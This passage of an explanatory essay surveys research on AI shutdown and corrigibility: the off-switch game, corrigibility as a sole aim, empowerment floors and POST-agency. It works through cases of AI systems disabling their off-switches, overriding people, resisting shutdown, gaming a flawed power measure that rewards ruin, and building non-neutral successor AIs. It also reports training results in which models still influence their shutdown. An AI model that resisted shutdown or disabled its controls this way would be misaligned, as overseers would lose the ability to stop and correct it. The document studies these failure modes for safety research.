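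All these results assume that the objectives stay in place. Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI that someone has tampered with will ever violate the conditions. Checking its behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, however.

### Making correction the whole aim

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose removing the task from the AI's objective. The AI's only aim would be to empower a designated person or group, its "principal", to understand, guide, correct and control it. The principal would supply all other goals as instructions.

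This differs from giving the principal as many options as possible. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry. An AI that donates the unexpired cans to a food bank fails their test, because it is pursuing a goal other than the principal's power to correct it. An AI that maximised the principal's general options would have a reason to keep the cans, since the principal could still eat them or throw them away later. In another example, the AI finds the refrigerator door open, closes it and tells the principal what it has done. The principal can still warm the food if they wanted it warm, but nobody could undo the spoilage if the door had been left open by mistake.

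With this aim, the self-term disappears from the comparison. The dependence gap no longer includes help with cooking or getting around the house, and it includes the losses of a thousand users only if they are principals. It still includes control over the AI itself, which a permanent shutdown also ends. Suppose the principal can steer the AI in ways worth 3 bits, besides being able to stop it. If a designer measured this control in bits and had the AI add it up over time, d would be 3. At γ = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the switch would have to be worth more than 2.97 bits, the same threshold as for the household robot without a self-term.

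Potham and Harms describe an AI that accepts shutdown unconditionally and treats ignoring even one command as taking power from the principal. They propose several ways to train it, including examples of corrigible behaviour, feedback from people or other AIs, and rewards based on a formal measure of corrigibility. Their paper is a research agenda with no experimental results.

Harms proposed a formal measure in 2024 and later found that it rewards disaster. The measure takes the average of how well the outcome suits the wants that a person's action expresses, even if the person acted by mistake and wants something else. It then subtracts the average of how well the outcome suits randomly chosen wants when the person's action expresses their actual wants. Harms intended the subtraction to give a powerless person a score of zero.

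For example, a person is equally likely to want pizza or cake. The food they want is worth 100, the other is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −100 either way. The AI hears the person's order and also knows which food they really want.

| What the AI does | First average | Second average | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves the order | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Serves mistaken orders, ruins the world after sincere ones | 0 | −100 | 100 |

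The second AI scores higher because its disasters lower the average that the measure subtracts. People usually order what they want, so this AI would usually ruin the world.

Harms considered dropping the subtracted part, but an AI might then gather power while waiting for an unclear instruction to become clear. He concluded that the formula should serve only as a cautionary tale. Several other researchers had missed the flaw, which he found while working on a toy problem.

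He still considers corrigibility a better target than human values as a whole, but has become less confident that developers could reach it by gradual correction. An AI whose behaviour is almost right may need a very different design to become fully right. Testing may also remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault, as when a mechanic stops an engine from rattling but doesn't know the cause.

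### Treating a press as information

Expecting to learn from the switch can also give an AI a reason to leave it alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0.

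Suppose the kitchen robot plans to keep running the dishwasher. It puts a 70 per cent chance on this being worth 10 to the person, and a 30 per cent chance on a cracked pipe, in which case carrying on is worth −20. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

If the robot waits and the person always chooses correctly, the robot gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, an average of 7. If the person presses the switch, the robot learns that the pipe is cracked and that continuing would leave the person 20 worse off. The robot therefore gains an average of 6 by leaving the switch working, even though it expected its plan to do more good than harm.

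Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is better if the robot thinks its plan could turn out good or bad. They also prove that a robot certain of the plan's value waits only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting in the example is worth 7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e. The table gives the highest error rate at which the robot waits, for different levels of confidence that the pipe is sound.

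| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of waiting, no errors | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure overrides a person who is right 97 times out of 100. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off-switch within the child's reach.

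For a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula:

gain from waiting = σ² × (how strongly the person's choice follows the plan's value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

The first part is what the robot gains because the switch is not pressed at random, and the second is what it would lose if it were.

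A robot that values only empowerment lacks the first part, because learning that the person wants it off does not change what they can do. The analysis of the pause and destroy buttons also uses fixed press probabilities, which makes each press a random event. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if presses are random, the robot never does better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting at once and switching itself off. The human term does add b bits for keeping the switch, but this rewards having the option, and the reward would be the same if the person never used the switch wisely.

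Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way, in which the AI starts out knowing nothing about people's goals and gradually gives more weight to the likelier ones. This could restore some of the reason to defer. Suppose some goals require the robot to be on and the rest, with a total weight of 1/9, require it to be off. The gap is then log₂ 8, or 3 bits in favor of staying on. If a person presses the switch and this raises the weight of the second group to 1/2, the gap falls to zero. If the weight rises to 0.9, the gap is 3.2 bits in favor of switching off. How far the weight should rise depends on how reliably the person presses the switch when they have reason to, so this AI would also need a good model of human error.

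Designers can't simply make the AI as unsure as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified was more willing to wait but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out about the pipe for itself, and then decide whether to stop.

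### A floor under human power

Human power can also serve as a limit on an AI that pursues something else. Heitzig and Potham mention, as possible rules, that people's long-term power must not decrease over time or must not fall below its starting value. The simple model of permanent shutdown gives an idea of what such rules would do to an off-switch. Take a person with 10 bits of power with the robot on and 7 with it off, a switch worth one bit, γ at 0.99 and q at 0.01. The discounted totals are:

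| Situation | Long-term human power (bits) |
|---|---|
| Running, switch disabled | 1,000 |
| Running, switch working | 901 |
| Shut down for good | 700 |

If the robot has to carry out the shutdown itself, obeying lowers the total from 901 to 700, so both rules forbid it. If the switch cuts the power directly, the robot has to decide beforehand whether to disable it. Leaving the switch in reach gives an expected total at the next step of 0.99 × 901 + 0.01 × 700, or about 899. This is also less than 901, so a rule applied to expected power forbids leaving the switch in reach. Disabling it raises the total to 1,000, which both rules allow.

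The rule therefore protects the switch less well than the objective it replaces. An AI that maximises human power tolerates a permanent off-switch if presses are rare enough. Under the rule, if the person has less power after the shutdown than before it, any chance of a press lowers expected power, whatever the value of b.

Allowing small decreases would help with pauses. A one-step pause lowers the total by 3 bits, a ten-step pause by about 29, and the permanent shutdown by 201. An allowance of 50 bits would let the robot accept short pauses but not its own destruction.

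The result then depends on the starting value. If the designers measure it before anyone turns the robot on, the person has 7 bits per step, or 700 in total. Permanent shutdown takes them back to exactly 700, which the second rule permits. But if they have since lost a skill worth one bit per step, such as cooking, shutdown leaves them with 600 and the rule forbids it.

Even a floor on human power that permits shutdown does not protect the switch, because a robot that disables the switch also stays above the floor. Whether the switch survives depends on the robot's other goals. The rule also doesn't stop a robot that is already harming someone. For example, a robot that keeps a person in a single room can continue to do so without lowering their power any further. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a constraint might be impossible to satisfy. If the person falls ill, their power may decrease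 whatever the robot does.

### No preference about how long to run

*The shutdown problem* argues that, under its assumptions, an AI that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. It also argues that an AI that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training AIs to have neither. Such an AI would prefer one course of events to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both.

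Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An AI that is indifferent between running for 10 steps and for 20 would prefer the longer run if someone added one bit to it. Thornley's AI would still have no preference, because it does not rank runs of different lengths. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, this AI maximises its expected score while ignoring how likely each length is.

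This would change the comparison for an AI that values empowerment. Suppose that a person has 10 bits with the robot running, the switch adds one, and the self-term adds another. Without discounting, and with the score ending at shutdown, the totals are:

| Length of the run | Switch working | Switch disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 120 | 110 |
| 20 steps | 240 | 220 |

Leaving the switch working is better at either length. Disabling it would make the longer run more likely, but this AI takes no account of that. The d + r·e bits no longer count against the switch, so any positive b protects it, however heavily the designers weight the AI's own empowerment. The AI would also have no reason to spend anything on talking people out of a press. (This assumes that disabling the switch does not rule out the shorter run entirely.)

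The human term and Thornley's condition complement each other. An AI that met Thornley's condition would ignore the chance of shutdown, so it would have no reason to resist it. But if b were 0, the AI would also have no reason to keep the button clear, and it might put the cupboard in front of the button because the kitchen looked slightly tidier that way. A positive b gives it a reason to put the cupboard in the other place.

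Training has so far achieved this only in part. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that shrinks when an AI keeps choosing runs of the same length, so that it learns to vary them. The paper's neutrality score is highest when an AI is equally likely to choose each available length. After this training, the probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen language model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These drops are substantial, but the models still influenced shutdown about a quarter of the time. An AI that is neutral about its own running time could also build another AI that is not neutral. Supporters of the approach expect people to notice, because a neutral AI would not give up anything to hide it.

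*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects to the reasoning behind the design. It compares a neutral AI to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, an AI that does its best within each length of run gives no weight to making a useful run longer, which is why the coin-collecting agents left coins behind. If breaking down counts as a shutdown, a household robot with this design would not go out of its way to avoid stairs that could break it.

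The paper also argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances. It focuses on cases where an AI's actions would lead to a catastrophe for humanity, and requires the AI in those cases to shut down on request and not try to prevent the request. It drops Thornley's condition that an AI must not try to cause its own shutdown, since an AI about to do terrible harm perhaps should do so. On this view, an AI's resistance to shutdown during a harmless task is weak evidence of how it would behave in the cases that matter most.

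Its other argument is that an AI may prefer to stop once someone has asked it to, even if it would otherwise rather continue. Similarly, a dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it, but may still prefer to drop it when told to. Thornley's first theorem assumes that an AI does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. An AI that cared about respecting people's wishes would violate this assumption, because it would prefer obeying a request to ignoring it even if everything else turned out the same. Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an aversion to tampering. The paper replies that they would need to do so only if the AI were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people's pleas to stop.

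That reply is less reassuring for an AI built to value empowerment, because such an AI gives no separate weight to people's requests. It loses at most the value of the switch by ignoring a request to stop, so it fits Thornley's assumption better than the dog does.

Stopping at once would still sometimes hurt people, as with the insulin pump and the robot steadying a ladder, so designers may want to list the circumstances in which the AI can delay. Someone then has to judge whether those circumstances hold, and if the AI does, it could again keep running because it overestimates d.
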